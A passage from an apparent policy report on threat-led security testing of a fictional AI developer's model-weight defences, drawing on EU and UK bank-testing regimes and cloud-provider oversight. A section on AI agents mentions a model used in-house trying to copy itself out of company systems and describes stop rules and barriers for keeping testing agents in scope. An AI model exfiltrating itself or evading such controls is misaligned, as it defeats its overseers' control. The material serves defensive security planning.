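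Copying a file of random numbers also doesn't show whether a thief could run the stolen model. This gap is smaller, because RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Tarnbrook should assume that a state could do it.

If the testers come across the real weights, they should stop and tell the control team. Once the control team has confirmed their access, it can count the flag as reached, because reaching the real weights proves more than reaching the substitute would.

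### Who approves the scope

The current form for Dutch tests, DNB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), requires approval from the control team, a top executive and the central bank's own testing team. DNB also wants senior managers to be able to understand the document. Tarnbrook's directors could not judge whether to include "storage cluster 7", but they would understand "the place where researchers keep copies of our models".

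Suppose Tarnbrook has such a place. Three hundred researchers run experiments there, and it contains full copies of the successor's latest snapshots. The head of research wants to leave it out because it is only a test system and an incident there could delay the next model. He would have a good case under the ECB's guidance for banks.

If it were left out, the testers could still pass through it, but it would have no flag, so they would have no reason to show that they could copy the weights from there. They might spend twelve weeks failing to break into the well-guarded main store. The authority could then issue a valid attestation while three hundred people had access to a much easier target.

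Tarnbrook could avoid this by listing every full copy of its weights before choosing any functions. A search of its storage for very large files would find copies that managers had forgotten, and the test manager could check part of the list. The document could also include a flag that applies everywhere, such as "gain access to a full copy of the successor's weights, wherever it is". The testers could then take the easiest route, as a thief would.

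The threat intelligence provider can later check the choice of flags. The ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) says the provider and the bank should review the flags once they know which scenarios the testers will use. If Tarnbrook's job advertisements mentioned the researchers' storage, the provider could ask why that storage had no flag. Under EU rules, the scope and flags can still change during the attack. However, a provider hired by the developer may be reluctant to challenge it.

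The authority should therefore make the final decision on what to test. In CBEST, the regulator writes the first draft of the scope, but a new authority would know too little about a developer's systems to do this well. It could instead publish a minimum list of assets and require developers to justify any omission. DNB does something similar for Dutch banks, which can take their critical functions from its general threat report. Within the company, the executive who signs the scope should not be the person responsible for finishing the next model on time.

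### What the testers may see

Tarnbrook's scope document could help a thief, because it describes where the company keeps its weights. The European Commission still requires the control team to share the document with the testers and the threat intelligence provider, and to assess the risks of giving outsiders sensitive information. DNB asks banks to leave out names and technical details that could identify them. Tarnbrook could also leave out each system's exact location and tell the testers only if they needed it as a leg-up.

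RUSI's paper is useful for deciding what else outsiders should see. In it, Hurel and colleagues examine the risks of giving outside evaluators different levels of access to a model, from asking it questions to full access to its weights and training data. They rate letting evaluators read the weights as a high risk for theft, and consider letting them change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall.

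Threat-led testers need neither permission. They have to understand Tarnbrook's network and staff, but not how its model works. They can use substitute files and dummy datasets to test the defences around the weights without authorised access to the weights.

Giving outsiders more access than they need is risky. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

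Several of the controls in RUSI's paper would suit Tarnbrook's test. The company could screen the testers, check their employer's security, require them to destroy the data they collect and give them accounts that expire automatically. Expiry matters most on the computers that run the models, where Hurel and colleagues think unwanted access is hardest to detect and revoke.

These controls are not enough on their own, because they depend on the developer deciding what the outsiders may see, and threat-led testers try to get access that nobody meant to give them. If they take over an administrator's account, they may be able to read the real weights even if their contract forbids it. Someone other than the testers should therefore record everything they do, and the control team should be able to cut off their access immediately.

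The paper has other limits as a guide. It excludes access by government regulators, so it does not settle what a test manager may see. Its risk ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access developers must give outsiders. The controls are still sensible, since most are established practice in computer security.

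The test should also cover the evaluators' accounts. Organisations that examined Tarnbrook's last model may still have working logins, and an attacker who stole one could enter as a trusted outsider. The testers could start by checking whether the company has closed all of these logins.

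## Imitating a top-tier state attacker inside an AI developer

Tarnbrook has chosen its flags, but its control team still has to decide which attacker the testers will imitate. The attacker it fears most is a state in RAND's highest class, OC5. No company could lawfully sell a full imitation of an OC5 operation, but a commercial test can imitate parts of one, usually by giving the testers something the state would have obtained itself.

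Experts disagree about what the strongest states can do. The experts RAND interviewed had fairly similar views of weaker attackers, but their opinions varied widely on human spies, suppliers and physical break-ins. On average, they thought that eight of the 38 ways to steal model weights were probably feasible only for states. A test that used only the methods of criminal gangs would leave out these eight.

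### What a state has, and what testers can use instead

| The state's advantage | Substitute in a test | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed vulnerabilities | A leg-up that gives the access such a flaw would provide | Whether the flaw exists, and whether anyone would notice an attacker using it |
| Recruited insiders | A planted account, or an employee who agrees to cooperate | Whether a real employee would give in, and whether colleagues would notice |
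| Access through suppliers | A supplier that lends the testers an account | Whether the state could break into the supplier |
| Years of time | Information that would take months to collect, or a short sample of a slow theft | Whether the defenders would notice something in the second year |
| Freedom from the law | A tabletop discussion, or a harmless approach to employees | How people behave under real threats |

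An undisclosed vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Testers occasionally find one, but RAND expects capable attackers to have several at any time. A flaw in a popular browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, yet a state that already has one can use it again for very little. A developer that estimated the cost of an attack from the purchase price would therefore overestimate its security.

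In Lantern, the control team could assume that the state knows of an unreported flaw in the software on employees' laptops, and give the testers control of one laptop. Tarnbrook loses little by skipping the break-in, because it cannot repair a flaw that nobody has reported, and it can still find out whether the next layer of defence holds. But a test with only one leg-up may be too lenient, since a state that knows of several flaws could use one against each layer. If the testers get stuck at the next layer, the control team could grant a second leg-up and record the results separately.

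States do not always need such flaws. In the Bank of England's 2025 review, the NCSC describes Volt Typhoon, a highly capable group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the United States. The group uses valid accounts and the tools already on a victim's network, so its activity looks like ordinary work. Testers can imitate these methods quite faithfully.

To imitate an insider, the control team could create an account for a fictitious new employee. An employee who agrees to cooperate would be more realistic, because her account has a history and her colleagues expect her to use certain systems. She would need a written promise that nobody will punish her if the blue team catches her. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A volunteer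 is not in debt, frightened or angry, so her colleagues would see no such behaviour. The test would therefore cover Tarnbrook's technical defences against insiders but not its employees' ability to notice warning signs in a colleague.

Her job also affects the result. For SL3, RAND would let no more than twenty people make copies of the weights. Choosing one of those twenty would make the attack very easy, and choosing an accountant might make it too hard. A state would recruit whomever it could get, so the control team could choose her job at random from those with access to the research network.

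A state's time is harder for testers to replace. Suppose an intruder could take one gigabyte a day out of Tarnbrook without anyone noticing. A state could copy a one-terabyte set of weights in 1,000 days, or less than three years. Testers who did this for twelve weeks would have about 8%. They could learn from two weeks of copying whether it set off an alarm, but not whether an analyst would eventually spot the pattern. For SL4, RAND therefore proposes hardware that limits total output, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. A full copy would then take twenty years, and testers could check within days whether the limit worked.

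Testers can't blackmail a researcher or threaten her family, even with the company's permission. Instead, the control team and senior managers could talk through a hypothetical case and decide whom she should call and how the company would protect her. Testers could also pose as recruiters and ask employees about their work, without offering money, to see how many report the contact. RAND recommends similar exercises. But all these exercises test only whether people report a suspicious stranger, which is much easier than reporting someone who is blackmailing them.

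### Where the intelligence would come from

Commercial intelligence companies see attacks on many clients and can describe how known groups work, but they know less about the most careful attackers. According to RAND, most advanced groups stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Scenarios based only on published cases would therefore mostly imitate attackers who got caught.

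Tarnbrook's own records could fill part of the gap, though they cover only the attacks that the company noticed. They include failed logins, fraudulent emails, and perhaps job applicants with false histories or customers who seem interested in the company's internal systems. The ECB wants banks to give the threat intelligence provider examples of recent attacks, and it lets the provider work with the bank's own intelligence staff if the control team's leader first takes steps to keep the test secret. At a young company, those staff probably also defend the network, so the control team might have to give an ordinary reason for requesting the records, such as an annual risk review.

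An intelligence agency may know which foreign service wants Tarnbrook's weights and how that service usually breaks in. The agency cannot put this in a report to a private company without endangering its sources. It could instead check scenarios that others have written, as the NCSC does for government departments in GBEST.

Suppose the provider uses public information to write six scenarios and sends them to the agency. The agency marks each one "realistic", "too weak" or "unrealistic" and gives no reasons. If it marks only the supplier scenario as too weak, staff at Tarnbrook might guess that the agency knows about a break-in at one of their suppliers. A spy among them could make the same guess and warn his own service, which would then change its methods.

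The agency could make such guesses less reliable by commenting on every scenario and always suggesting a few changes based on public information. It could also give all developers the same list of attackers and starting points, though the advice would then fit each company less well. If the agency knew of an actual break-in at a supplier, it should warn Tarnbrook at once rather than wait for the testers to find it.

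Staff whom the government has vetted for access to secrets would allow a fuller exchange. EU rules already let an authority reject a bank's providers that do not meet additional requirements under national security law, according to the European Commission. For Lantern, two people at the provider and the leader of the control team might hold a clearance. The agency could explain its concerns to them in a government building, and they could then write a scenario that revealed no secrets.

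The testers and most of the board would still not know why the scenario took that form. This would matter less if the testers reached the weights through the supplier, because Tarnbrook would then have evidence of the weakness that everyone could examine. If they failed, the board could not judge whether the scenario had been worth the money.

Clearance requirements could also limit who can take part. If a developer has researchers and offices in many countries, its best-qualified employee may not be eligible, and a provider cleared in one country may not be acceptable in another.

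Finally, intelligence agencies also steal secrets. RAND warns that a developer will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The agency needs to see the scenarios, but not the testers' full report on how to reach the weights. Tarnbrook could instead give it a short summary of which assumptions proved realistic.

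### Three scenarios for Lantern

The most common scenarios in the Bank of England's 2025 tests involved suppliers, social engineering and malicious insiders. Tarnbrook's control team chooses three similar ones. In each, a foreign state wants the successor model but starts from a different place.

**Outside intrusion.** The testers start with public information and have four weeks to get in. If they fail, they receive control of one engineer's laptop, to simulate the use of an undisclosed vulnerability. Their flag is the marked substitute file in the main weight store.

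In the insider scenario, a research engineer has agreed to cooperate with the testers. They tell her what they want, and she uses only the access her job gives her. The testers have two flags to capture: access to a full copy of the successor, wherever it is, and a changed record in the dummy training dataset.

**Supplier.** A small company maintains Tarnbrook's monitoring software. With the supplier's written consent, the control team gives the testers a technician's account. The testers' flag is the right to switch off the monitoring, which a state might want to do before copying files.

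Suppose the testers fail to get in from outside and receive the laptop at the end of week four. In week nine they reach the main store and send the substitute file to the agreed computer. The blue team notices two days later. In the insider scenario, the engineer can change the dummy record, but she cannot access the weights because a second person has to approve her request. In the supplier scenario, within a week the testers gain the right to switch off the monitoring, and nobody notices.

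These results give Tarnbrook clear priorities. The supplier's account has far too many permissions, and in the first scenario Tarnbrook detected the attack too late to prevent the theft. The rule requiring two people to approve access to the weights worked as intended.

### The chance of getting in and the chance of going further

Like Oostkade's second test, all three scenarios give conditional results. They show what an attacker could do from a given starting point, but not how likely a state is to get into Tarnbrook.

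Suppose that an attacker who controls an engineer's laptop has a 50% chance of reaching and copying the weights. The danger to Tarnbrook still depends on the chance of getting control of a laptop:

| Chance of getting in | Chance of copying the weights once inside | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |

The first row might describe a criminal gang and the last a top-tier state. The test with the laptop would look the same in all three cases. The testers spent four weeks failing to get in from outside, which is some evidence about the gang's chance of getting in but very little about the state's.

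The control team also cannot establish the 50% figure from a single test. One success proves only that the chance is not zero. Testers with a 50% chance of success in each of three independent attempts would fail all three one time in eight, so even a series of failures could be luck.

Repeated attacks add to the danger, because Tarnbrook has to stop every one. If a state makes ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same strong defence may stop all ten, but the attacker also learns from each failure.

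The test plan can at least set aside separate time for getting in, moving through the systems and getting out, as the European Commission requires of testers. Getting out matters more at a developer than at a bank, because testers at a bank may be finished once they create a false payment, whereas a thief at Tarnbrook still has to move an enormous file past the defenders. If the testers have not reached the weight store by week nine, the control team could place them there and give them the remaining three weeks to try to get the substitute file out. RAND proposes such an exercise for SL4, with a team that starts at the server that stores the weights.

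### What success and failure show

If the testers capture a flag, Tarnbrook can conclude that a top-tier state could probably use the same route, since the state has more people, time and tools. This holds only if the state could plausibly obtain the access the testers started with. Success with a stolen laptop is therefore strong evidence of a weakness. If the testers start with the password of the weight store's administrator, their success may show only that the administrator has the access his job requires.

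The testers' failure supports a much weaker conclusion. Tarnbrook could reasonably tell its board that it had closed the easier routes, and perhaps that a criminal group of similar size would have struggled. It could not say that it had withstood a state attack, even if the scenario named a state, because three testers do not have the resources of a foreign intelligence service.

The same reasoning applies to detection. If the blue team misses the testers, it would probably miss a more careful state attacker. Even if it catches them, it might still miss a state, because testers under time pressure take risks that a patient attacker would avoid. Tarnbrook should therefore treat the two days as an optimistic estimate of how long it would take to notice a state.

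An authority could prevent misleading claims by requiring developers to state the team's starting point and size whenever they report a result. "Testers did not obtain the weights" would then become "four testers who started with an engineer's laptop did not obtain the weights in eight weeks". This would give outsiders something to evaluate, though it sounds less impressive.

### Secrecy in a young company

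A large bank can put two security experts in the control team and still have plenty of defenders who are unaware of the test. At Tarnbrook, perhaps three people understand the defences around the weight store. If one of them joins the control team, only two are left to be tested. The company could instead choose an engineer who built the storage system but does not monitor it, or someone who recently moved from security to another job.

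Young companies tend to share information freely. If every employee can search the company's documents and read most of its chat channels, a code name will not keep the test secret for long, because a curious analyst could look up who attends the meetings held under that name. The control team would do better to work on separate computers and accounts, and to pay the testers through a law firm or a budget that few people can see.

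A small blue team might also concentrate on the testers and miss a real intruder. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time analysts, before holidays and illness. A company with six analysts often has only one at work. If that analyst spends a week chasing the testers, nobody is watching for other intruders. The control team could hire an outside company to monitor the network as well, tell it about the test, and have it report any activity that the testers do not recognise as theirs.

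A test that ran through the launch of a new model would be more realistic, provided the control team could suspend it quickly if the launch went wrong. The control team may want to avoid such busy periods, but real attackers have no reason to. The group that reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so on launch day.

### AI agents among the defenders and the testers

An AI agent is a model that can plan a task and carry it out with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands. Frontier developers can use agents to monitor their own networks. An agent might check every login record, detect an unusual login at three in the morning and block the account within seconds.

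The control team can ask a manager to wait before she shuts down a group of servers, but it may not hear about an agent's decision until the servers have stopped. Tarnbrook should therefore decide before the test which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. It needs these rules even without a test, because a false alarm could also lead an agent to interrupt the successor's training.

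An agent that can search the company's email could also discover the test by finding the testers' contract and connecting it with a strange login. The control team has to keep its documents away from the blue team's agents as well as its analysts. A detection may also affect later scenarios more than it would with human defenders, because the company can pass what one agent has learned to all the others at once.

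The testers will want agents too. The Bank of England lists automation with AI among the techniques of highly capable attackers, so a test done only by hand would be less realistic. Agents might also reduce the state's advantage in undisclosed vulnerabilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and confirmation that attackers can exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Three testers with a thousand agents may be able to do work that once took a much larger team. The test report should therefore state how many people took part, which models they used, and how much computing power they used.

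Choosing which model the testers should use is difficult. If they use a competitor's service, they may send the competitor a description of Tarnbrook's network. If they use Tarnbrook's own public service, the staff who monitor customers for misuse may notice the testers' preparations. A model that the testers run on their own computers avoids both problems, but it may be less capable than the one a state would use, particularly if the state has already stolen a better one.

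Tarnbrook's agents are also possible insiders. An agent that helps researchers may have more access than any one of them, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a model used inside a company could try to copy itself out of the company's systems. The control team could test this by planting an agent that has a research agent's permissions but takes instructions from the testers. This test would fit well as the one forward-looking scenario that EU rules allow.

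### Keeping the testers' agents within the scope

Agents that act faster than people can follow might attack systems outside the scope of the test. A single mistake in the settings, such as a wrong address on the list of targets, could cause this.

The danger is greater in a threat-led test than on an isolated practice network, because the test takes place on a working network connected to customers, suppliers and the internet. The testers' agents would have to reach some of these systems and leave others alone. Organisations outside the scope would not have agreed to an attack, and an accidental break-in could be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

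Because an instruction to stay within the scope is not enough, the control team should route the agents' traffic through equipment that blocks every destination not on an approved list. Someone other than the testers should control that list. Before the attack, an engineer can check the barrier by trying to reach a harmless computer that the control team owns and has left off the list. She should repeat the check whenever somebody changes the network, since the change may open a gap.

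The test's own documents need protection too. An agent told to capture a flag might instead break into the control team's files or the threat intelligence provider's computers to find the list of flags. Those systems need to be out of the agents' reach, and the testers should reward an agent only for a route that a human has checked.

The weekly reports that suffice for human testers would come far too late. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes about 60,000 in a week. Tarnbrook therefore needs stop rules that work automatically:

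- If an agent contacts a system outside the scope, all agents stop, and only the control team's leader can restart them.
- If the independent record of the agents' actions fails, they stop too, because nobody can supervise what nobody can see.
- Each agent's access expires after a few hours unless a human tester renews it.
- The number of agents and the ways they can communicate have fixed limits, so that a mistake by one does not become an attack by hundreds.
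- If an agent has reached another organisation, the control team tells that organisation and the authority immediately, even if this reveals the test.

The switch that stops the agents must be on a system they cannot change. The testers should try it in a rehearsal with all the agents running, then check that no copies are still active on other machines.

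## Testing the cloud providers that hold critical assets

Oostkade's board can authorise testers to attack Oostkade's own systems, but not those of a cloud provider that also stores patient records for a hospital. This matters because many banks now rent computers and storage from such providers. The Bank of England cites greater reliance on cloud services as one reason the financial sector is increasingly exposed to attacks.

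Suppose Oostkade runs its payment system on machines that belong to Stratholm, an invented cloud provider with thousands of customers. Stratholm often runs several customers' programs on one machine and uses software to keep the programs apart. Testers who broke through that software might be able to read a hospital's records, and if they crashed it, they might stop an airline's bookings. Neither the hospital nor the airline has agreed to a test. But if the testers avoided Stratholm, they would leave untested a route a real attacker could use.

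### What EU law requires of providers

Under DORA, a provider must take part in a bank's test if the provider's systems support a critical function covered by the test. The bank must arrange the provider's participation and remains responsible for following the rules. Article 30 strengthens the bank's position by requiring contracts for such services to oblige the provider to cooperate.

A few of the provider's employees may join the control team, but the provider's defenders must not know about the test. If they notice the testers, the European Commission requires the bank to make sure that the control team learns of it. Otherwise, Stratholm might mistake the test for a real break-in and warn all its customers.

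In an ordinary test, the bank hires the testers even when they attack a provider. Article 26(4) allows a pooled test instead, in which several financial firms share one test of a provider. According to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, if the provider's participation is reasonably likely to harm its services to customers outside DORA's scope or the confidentiality of their data, the bank and the provider may agree in writing that the provider will hire the outside testers. One designated financial firm directs the test. Recital 60, in the copy by the law firm Hannes Snellman, limits pooled testing to cases where such harm is reasonably likely.

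A large general-purpose cloud could probably meet this condition easily because it has many customers besides the banks covered by DORA, but a provider that served only those banks could not, however much a test might disrupt them.

The arrangement gives Stratholm more control over who enters its systems, but it also lets Stratholm choose and pay its own testers. Banks have the same conflict of interest in ordinary tests. The designated bank and the authority therefore need to check the testers' experience and make sure the contract does not exclude systems that Stratholm would rather not have tested.

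A joint test is the equivalent for firms in one corporate group. For example, if Oostkade and a sister insurer used the same group IT company, they could take one test together. The European Commission prefers a joint test to separate tests where it saves money and work without making the testing weaker.

### Three banks and one cloud

Brennfeld and Valmora, two invented banks in other EU countries, also depend on Stratholm. Brennfeld keeps its customers' accounts there, and Valmora keeps its records of who owns which securities. All three banks are due for a test, and they agree with Stratholm to run one pooled test.

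Oostkade's authority contacts the other two authorities, and together they assess whether a pooled test is feasible. They designate Oostkade to conduct the test because it uses the widest range of Stratholm's services, so Oostkade's authority leads. Brennfeld's authority appoints its own test manager, while Valmora's only observes.

The ECB advises keeping the group small and including only firms that really depend on the same systems. If Valmora used Stratholm just for its public website, it would learn little from a joint test and should take a separate one. The ECB also suggests that the control teams agree among themselves before they meet the authorities and the hired companies.

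Each control team assesses the risks to its own bank. Valmora's team worries about the last day of the quarter, when the bank settles many trades, and Brennfeld's team worries about customers losing access to their money. Oostkade's team also has to consider the risks of testing three banks together. For example, if Brennfeld's analysts discovered the test and warned colleagues at the other banks, all three tests could fail.

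The banks still need scenarios against their own functions, but at least one scenario must include the provider's underlying systems. Three separate tests would need nine scenarios, three for each bank. If the authorities let one scenario against Stratholm count for all three banks, the pooled test would need only seven, and Stratholm would face one such attack instead of three. The attack might still last longer than the usual twelve-week minimum, because its length has to reflect the number of firms and providers involved.

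In the shared scenario, a criminal group has taken over the account of a Stratholm support engineer. Stratholm creates a dummy customer with the same protection as the banks. The testers' flag is the right to open this customer's storage, and they capture it in week five. They do not touch any real customer's data, but show that an intruder with the engineer's account could probably have read the banks' files.

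Unless the lead authority decides otherwise, each bank must complete every remaining step, including its repair plan. According to the European Commission, the plan must name the bank's staff or functions responsible for each repair. But only Stratholm can change what its support engineers are allowed to do. Oostkade might name the manager who oversees the contract, who can demand the repair but not carry it out. If Stratholm delayed, three supervisors could press the three banks to demand the repair from Stratholm. The contract should therefore set a deadline for repairs and let the testers try the same route again.

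Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a real pooled test has taken place, because the attestation goes to the tested firms and the authorities do not appear to have published even the total number of compulsory tests.

### Third parties in CBEST

Britain's CBEST leaves more to the individual firm. If a firm outsources an important system, the Bank of England expects it to approach the provider early and make the necessary arrangements. The provider's staff can join the control group, under the same secrecy rules as its other members.

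The Bank of England has a separate guide to outsourcing and third-party scenarios. Under its main guide, a firm identifying which foreign authorities to involve in a cross-border test should consider where its providers are and which authority is responsible for them. A British bank that rented from Stratholm might therefore want to involve an authority in Stratholm's home country, even if the bank had no customers there.

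A firm such as Marlpit could give the testers a technician's account instead of having them attack the provider. This tests the firm's own defences, but not whether Stratholm would have kept the intruder out.

### Supervising the providers directly

The EU and the UK have both created ways to supervise important providers directly. DORA's first article, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke, provides for an Oversight Framework for critical technology providers. In November 2025 the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published their first list of these providers, which named nineteen, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

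One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider refuses to supply information or admit inspectors, the overseer can fine it daily for up to six months, at up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover. The recommendations are not binding, but national authorities can, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of a provider. DORA does not expressly give the overseer power to order a threat-led test.

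In the UK, the Treasury decides which providers to designate as "critical third parties". According to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024), the regulators recommend candidates after considering, among other things, how heavily financial firms rely on the same provider (concentration) and how important its services are (materiality). The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not having designated any providers and asked it to designate the main cloud and AI providers by the end of 2026.

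The final rules in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) came with a policy on disciplinary measures and guidance on reports by outside experts. According to FinregE's *PS16/24*, a software vendor's summary, designated providers must regularly carry out testing and scenario analysis. In a scenario exercise, Stratholm's managers might explain how they would restore service after losing a data centre, but the exercise would not show whether somebody could take over a support engineer's account unnoticed.

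### Objections from providers and banks

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, argued that parts of the UK proposals, including those on scenario testing, did not fit how cloud providers operate or how customers use them. The objection has some merit, because a provider that designed a scenario alone might not know which of its machines ran a bank's payments. But the banks could supply this information, so the objection is a better argument for involving customers in a test than for leaving the provider out.

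The danger to other customers is more serious. Dummy customers, narrow flags and the power to suspend the attack reduce this danger but cannot remove it. If a step could crash a machine that a hospital uses, the testers should try it only on separate equipment, even though the result would be less realistic.

Providers could also complain about the number of tests. If forty of the roughly eighty banking groups facing compulsory tests rented from the same cloud, and each was tested once every three years, the cloud would face about thirteen simulated attacks a year. If four banks shared each test, it would face three or four.

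Banks may worry that a pooled test will reveal their weaknesses to competitors. The ECB lets the parties decide whether to submit combined documents or separate ones for each firm. Separate reports would suit Oostkade, Brennfeld and Valmora better, with one shared report on Stratholm. The banks would still have to share some information during planning, which is another reason to keep the group small.

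A bank might also argue that it should not have to answer for systems it does not control. AWS pointed out that the UK proposals would not reduce banks' responsibility for their outsourcing. The Bank of England likewise told payment companies in guidance that boards "cannot outsource their responsibilities", according to the technology news site The Stack. It is reasonable to hold a bank responsible for its choice of provider and the terms of the contract, but less reasonable to hold it responsible for a flaw inside a cloud that no customer may inspect. A regulator would have a better chance of getting such a flaw fixed.

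### Which AI developers rent their computers

The largest AI developers obtain their computing power in different ways. At the end of 2025, their main arrangements were roughly as follows:

| Developer | Main source of computing power |
|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres, which also serve its cloud customers |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with some rented capacity |
| xAI | Its own large data centres in the Memphis area |
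| OpenAI | Rented from several companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon |
| Anthropic | Rented mainly from Amazon and Google, with a further agreement with Microsoft |

These arrangements change quickly, so a developer would need to draw up a new list of its providers for each test. The list should include companies that run a finished model for customers as well as those that provide computers for training, since both may hold the weights.

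A developer that owns its data centres can authorise more of a test itself, though it may still lease the building or depend on an outside maintenance company. Google's AI researchers share infrastructure with its cloud customers, so an attack on that infrastructure could endanger those customers. The EU's joint test would be a useful model for Google, since its AI and cloud businesses belong to the same group.

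### Weights on a rented machine

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of security, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider usually protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers separate from one another, while the customer protects its own accounts, programs and data. The exact division depends on the service and the contract.

Suppose Stratholm is the cloud company that rents Tarnbrook its serving computers. A thief could reach the weights on them in several ways:

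| Part of the system | Who controls it | A thief's possible route | Consent the testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Tarnbrook | Use a stolen administrator's account | Tarnbrook's, within Stratholm's rules for customers |
| Program that runs the model | Tarnbrook | Exploit a flaw and read the server's memory | Tarnbrook's, within Stratholm's rules for customers |
| Separation between customers | Stratholm | Rent a machine and break out of it | Stratholm's |
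| Stratholm's administration tools | Stratholm | Recruit a support engineer | Stratholm's |
| Buildings and machines | Stratholm or its landlord | Tamper with the equipment | Stratholm's and possibly the landlord's |

Without Stratholm's help, Lantern could cover only the first two rows. Tarnbrook might then tell its board that the testers had failed to reach the weights on its servers, although nobody had tried the routes through Stratholm.

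Encryption helps with some of these routes. If Tarnbrook alone holds the key, a Stratholm employee who copies the stored weights cannot use them. But encrypting the stored weights does not protect the readable copy in a server's memory. Some chips can shield that memory even from the cloud's own administrators, but Tarnbrook then has to trust the chip's design instead. Stratholm could run a dummy program on such a chip and let testers with administrator rights try to read the program's memory.

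### Three ways to test an AI developer's cloud

First, several developers could run a pooled test of a cloud they all use. Testers would then need to attack the shared layers only once, and each developer could put its own substitute file behind them. But under the banks' model, one developer would direct an attack on a company that holds its competitors' weights. Three banks can probably share a finding about Stratholm more safely than three AI developers can, because a bank has little use for another bank's customer records, while a developer could gain a lot from a rival's weights. An independent body would therefore have to direct the test and give each developer only the findings that affect it.

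The second option, which needs no new law, is a clause in each developer's cloud contract. The Bank of England already expects payment system operators to have written agreements for material outsourcing that cover certain core areas, as explained in *Updated outsourcing and third-party risk management* (2026). Tarnbrook's clause could name the systems that testers may attack and require Stratholm to provide a dummy customer and a contact who is always available, and to make repairs by a fixed date. AI developers are among cloud providers' largest customers, so they may have more bargaining power than a medium-sized bank. But a developer that urgently needs scarce chips may not want to delay a deal over a test.

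Separate clauses would lead to repeated attacks on the same systems. If four developers each rented from the same three clouds, one round of tests would involve twelve attacks, four on each cloud.

Finally, an authority could test the cloud providers directly. It would need only three attacks in this example, and it could insist on repairs that benefited every customer. But it would need a legal power to order such tests. The EU's overseers do not expressly have that power even for finance. The tests also would not reveal whether Tarnbrook had given too many employees access to its own cloud account.

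The best division of work may be for an authority to test the layers that customers share and for each developer to test its own accounts and programs under a contract clause. The developer's test could start where the authority's ended. If the authority's testers had gained a support engineer's rights at Stratholm, Tarnbrook could give its own testers the same rights over a dummy server as a leg-up and find out whether its encryption still protected the substitute file. Until an authority has the power to test the shared layers, contract clauses are the most practical way to begin. A pooled test looks less attractive for AI developers than for banks, unless the developers trust somebody else to direct it.

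### Clouds that belong to rivals or investors

Google rents computers to Anthropic and develops competing models. Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models. By the end of 2025, all three had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and Microsoft owned a large share of OpenAI.

A cloud provider that joined a rival AI developer's control team could learn where the developer keeps its weights and which defences it considers weak. If the provider also hired the testers, as in an EU pooled test, it would choose who attacks its rival. The developer could limit this risk by admitting only named cloud employees who have no role in developing models and telling them only about the systems they operate. The testers should have a separate contract with the developer and report findings about its accounts and programs only to the developer.

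The interests of a cloud provider that has invested in the developer are harder to predict. The theft of a model could reduce the value of its stake, so it has a reason to want a demanding test. It might also want to avoid an embarrassing result shortly before the developer raises money or sells shares to the public, particularly if the weakness was in its own cloud. The developer's board might hesitate to press for repairs from a company that supplies its money and computers. The contract should therefore require the cloud provider to send any finding about its own systems to the authority as well as to the developer.

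## Which authority could run the tests

Tarnbrook's contract can require Stratholm to report its findings to an authority, but no country appears to have made any authority responsible for threat-led tests of AI developers. An existing agency could take on that responsibility, and experience with testing banks shows what it would need.

The agency needs the power to order a test and insist on repairs. DNB relied on institutions to volunteer, but it also supervised them, and Ofcom can order a telecoms test but keeps that power in reserve. The agency also needs test managers who can recognise when a scope is too narrow or a leg-up too generous, and intelligence about foreign states, which commercial providers mostly lack.

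Developers also have to trust the agency to keep their secrets. In his testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on when information that companies voluntarily give the government may become public. Without that guidance, Tarnbrook's lawyers might advise against writing down how the testers reached the weights.

The testing staff should work separately from officials who impose penalties. This separation is hard to maintain if the testing authority can also order repairs. DNB, the Dutch central bank, kept testing and enforcement in separate departments. For AI, one agency could run the tests and another could handle enforcement.

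### Candidates in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, has the closest working relationship with developers. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than forty evaluations of AI models, including some unreleased ones. Developers often give it models with weakened safeguards, and it can test them in classified settings. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's evaluators examine what a model can do but don't test whether someone could steal it.

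The center has also had a bad year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A director appointed in April lasted only days, and the next one resigned after a few months. Now called CAISSI, the center has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this arrangement will bring the center more money, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings. Not publishing would not in itself disqualify the center, since banks' test results are secret too. But a threat-led test can last more than a year, and a developer would not want the center's leadership to change twice during it.

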